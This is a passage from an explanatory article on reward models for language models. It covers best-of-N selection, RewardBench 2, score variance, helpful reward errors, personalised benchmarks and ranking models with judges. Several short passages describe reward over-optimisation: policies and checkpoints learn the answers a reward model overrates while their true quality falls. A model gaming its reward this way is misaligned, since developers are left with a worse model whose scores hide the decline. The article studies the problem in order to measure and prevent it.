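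With a suitable β, the new method's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, and drawing more answers doesn't weaken the guarantee. However, the user still has to tune β, because setting it correctly requires knowing C(π*) and ε.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school and advanced maths problems, where the true reward is whether the final answer is correct. A small language model, Phi-3-Mini, wrote the answers. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the model's answers without selection.

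| Reward model (parameters) | School maths, best of 8,192 | School maths, new method | Advanced maths, best of 8,192 | Advanced maths, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers to school problems gave lower accuracy than not selecting. As the number of answers grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the reward model's score for the selected answers kept rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had described this pattern, called reward over-optimisation, in 2023.

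The choice of reward model mattered much more than the choice of method. The new method's scores in this table use the best β for each case. They never differed from best-of-N's by more than 6.5 points, and many of the differences were within the noise. Huang and colleagues expected small differences on tasks with only right and wrong answers because, under their theory, a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal on those tasks.

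### What benchmark accuracy predicts

RewardBench 2 is meant to help developers choose a reward model. Each of its 1,865 prompts comes with several answers, usually one good and three bad, so random choice would be right 25% of the time. The prompts cover factual accuracy, maths, safety, following precise instructions and staying on topic. A sixth group has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a reward model should score all the right answers above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The best reward model that Malik and colleagues tested scored 84.1% overall, but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

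They then tested whether these scores predict how well a reward model chooses answers. A language model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven other benchmarks, including maths, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models was used to select the answers it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of the answers it selected was 0.87.

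This is strong evidence that the benchmark helps in choosing a reward model for best-of-16. The evidence is weaker for much larger samples. A benchmark of 1,865 prompts could easily miss an error that affects one answer in 10,000. Such an error would almost never matter with 16 candidates, but it would often decide the result with 8,192. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among the top ten.

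The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, as expected. But reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60, as long as the reward model suited the policy being trained.

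Some high-scoring reward models worked poorly in PPO. Developers usually build a reward model by retraining an existing language model, and results dropped sharply when that model came from a different lineage than the policy. For example, reward models built on Meta's Llama Instruct often failed to improve a policy from the Tulu family, although both descend from the same original Llama model. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

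### Scores that are right but too close together

A reward model with perfect accuracy can still work poorly for training a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training also depends on score variance, which measures how much the scores differ across the policy's current answers.

Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often, with true rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Another scores them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, which puts the first two in the wrong order. Best-of-3 would select the right answer with either model. In training, the policy learns from the gaps between scores, and the first model's gaps are so small that its score variance is about 1,000 times lower than the second's.

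Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average score variance)^(−1/3)

so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum 10 times longer. The proof covers ordinary language models but assumes exact gradients and very small training steps. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets nearly every pair wrong. With 100 possible answers, a reward model that puts the best one far ahead and the other 99 in reverse order is right on only 2% of pairs, but it still pushes the policy towards the best answer.

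Multiplying all the scores by 30 would fix the three-answer example, and developers commonly rescale scores for this reason. But a single scale factor can't help if the scores vary widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

The variance also depends on the policy. With a reward model that separates terrible answers from decent ones but gives all decent answers nearly the same score, a weak policy can improve quickly while a good policy improves very slowly. So no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on an imperfect reward model with high variance could work better than training on the true reward.

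### Errors that help

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain another way a less accurate reward can train a better policy. In a simple model of training, the push towards an answer equals its current probability times how far its score exceeds the policy's average. A common answer with a fairly good score can therefore gain probability much faster than a rare answer with an excellent score.

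For example, suppose a policy gives the best answer (true reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre answer (0.8) 20% of the time and bad answers (−1) otherwise. The average reward is −0.62, so the push towards the best answer is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the push towards the mediocre one is 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.28. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The best answer's probability then barely increases, because the answer is rare and only slightly better than the average.

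If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy's average is −0.98 and only the best answer gets a positive push. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that learning one answer doesn't directly affect the others, but if the mediocre and best answers are similar, moving towards one can also help the other.

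The same effect appeared in a test with two formatting rules, such as starting the answer with a verb. A small language model received either half a point for each rule it followed or one point only if it followed both. When one rule was much easier at the start of training, the model could end up learning only that rule with half points, but it learned both with the stricter reward. When the rules were about equally easy, both kinds of reward usually worked.

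Other errors make little difference. If a bad answer's score is inaccurate but still low, the policy will avoid the answer anyway. If an answer is extremely rare, the policy seldom receives its score, so even a large error hardly affects training for a while. Shang and colleagues' result on rare answers covers a fixed training time and answers rare enough for that time. It is compatible with the earlier example, where training ended up favouring rare faulty answers, because the KL formula describes the policy at the end of training.

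Their main experiment trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They used a separate reward model as the true reward to measure improvement. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and this improvement was below 0.4 for all four language models and sometimes negative. They measured this accuracy on the prompts used in training, but the trends were similar for accuracy on RewardBench 2. Results were also similar when a different reward model supplied the true reward and when a GPT model judged the answers.

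A corrected accuracy measure ignores a mistake if the wrongly favoured answer still scores below the policy's average, because training would not move the policy towards that answer. It usually predicted improvement somewhat better than plain accuracy, but its correlations were also below 0.4.

### How both results can be true

A correlation of 0.87 for best-of-16 can coexist with correlations below 0.4 for training because training depends on more factors. Best-of-16 only requires the reward model to score the right answer highest among candidates from one fixed model. Training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, how often the policy gives each answer at the start, and which new answers it gives later.

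Malik and colleagues' own training results support this. If most decent reward models that suit the policy lead to similar results, accuracy can predict little about which of them will do best, and their ranking depends on other differences. Unfamiliar prompts can't fully explain the weak correlations, since Shang and colleagues found them even for accuracy on the training prompts. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had also found only a weak positive correlation in a synthetic setting, where reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality.

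A benchmark score is a good basis for choosing a reward model to pick among a few answers. For training, the score is useful mainly for ruling out bad reward models. A developer choosing among several good ones will probably learn more from a short training run with each.

### Unfamiliar prompts, answers and tastes

A reward model may also have to score text unlike its training data. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports a test in which accuracy fell from 72.3% on familiar prompts and answers to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones, and to 70.3% when they translated the prompts into other languages. The larger drop with altered answers is a concern for training, where the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers.

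*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models adapt when a prompt asks for a particular style. Each test case has four answers in different styles, each with a matching prompt in three phrasings. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a workshop for teenagers. The reward model that led RewardBench 2 with 84.1% got 68.0% on RMGAP. Random choice would get 50% on RMGAP's pairs and 25% on most of RewardBench 2, so the model's margin over chance fell by more than the 16.1-point difference in scores.

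*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests reward models on preferences that differ from person to person. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one answer that met the asker's known wishes and one that deliberately ignored them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer an average above 4 out of 5 for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. For meeting the asker's wishes, the first kind averaged about 4.9 and the second about 1.5. The highest accuracy any reward model reached in any of three subject areas was 75.9%.

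This figure doesn't measure how well reward models can adapt to a person, because the main test gave them no information about the person. They could do better than chance only because some personal wishes are common. Adding the person's earlier questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. When another model first turned those questions into a list of likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level.

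Ma and colleagues have only weak evidence for their claim that their benchmark predicts how well a reward model will work in practice. Its rank correlation with actual results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Both were higher than for two earlier personalised benchmarks, but they come from only six reward models, and a random ordering of six would reach 0.37 about one time in four. They point out that each accuracy figure is based on roughly a thousand comparisons, which makes the figures precise but doesn't make up for having so few reward models.

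### Ranking whole models

Someone choosing between trained language models can give them all the same prompts, score their answers with a reward model and compare the average scores. Because each model writes its own answers, this avoids the problem of missing actions that makes ranking from logged data difficult. The remaining risk is that the reward model scores the answers incorrectly.

Averaging a reward model's judgements over many prompts reduces the effect of random errors, but not of bias towards one language model. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 60% of prompts and model B on the other 40%. A reward model that is right 70% of the time, whichever model is better, will score A's answer higher on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of prompts. With 500 prompts, it has about a 96% chance of scoring A higher on the majority. Now suppose a second reward model is biased towards B's style,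 so it is right on 60% of the prompts where A is better and 90% of those where B is better. Its overall accuracy is higher, at 72%, but it scores A higher on only 40% of prompts, so it tends to rank B above A, and adding prompts makes this mistake more likely.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested this use on 63 language models, each answering the same 500 difficult prompts. The study ranked the models using eight reward models and 40 versions of language-model judges, which are general language models prompted to grade answers. It then compared these rankings with one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The table shows the agreement for some of the best, measured by Kendall's tau, a form of rank correlation.

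| Judge | Type | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Language model | 0.83 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Reward model | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | Language model | 0.82 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 0.80 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 0.79 |

An agreement of 0.82 means that about 91% of pairs of models were in the right order. Reward models with 8 billion parameters did about as well as much larger general models. The figures are slightly optimistic because they use whichever way of combining the scores worked best for each judge. The 63 models also differ greatly in quality, which makes many pairs easy to order.

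Gera and colleagues found that the judges most accurate on single answers were not always the best at ranking models, which is consistent with the example of the biased reward model. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* likewise suggests using accuracy to evaluate rankings of individual answers and rank correlation to evaluate rankings of models.

Developers also use average scores to choose between checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different stages of training. This is riskier if the same reward model was also used to train the model. Later checkpoints have had more time to learn the answers that the reward model overrates, so their average score can keep rising while their true quality falls. A second reward model not used in training can reveal this if it doesn't share the first one's errors.
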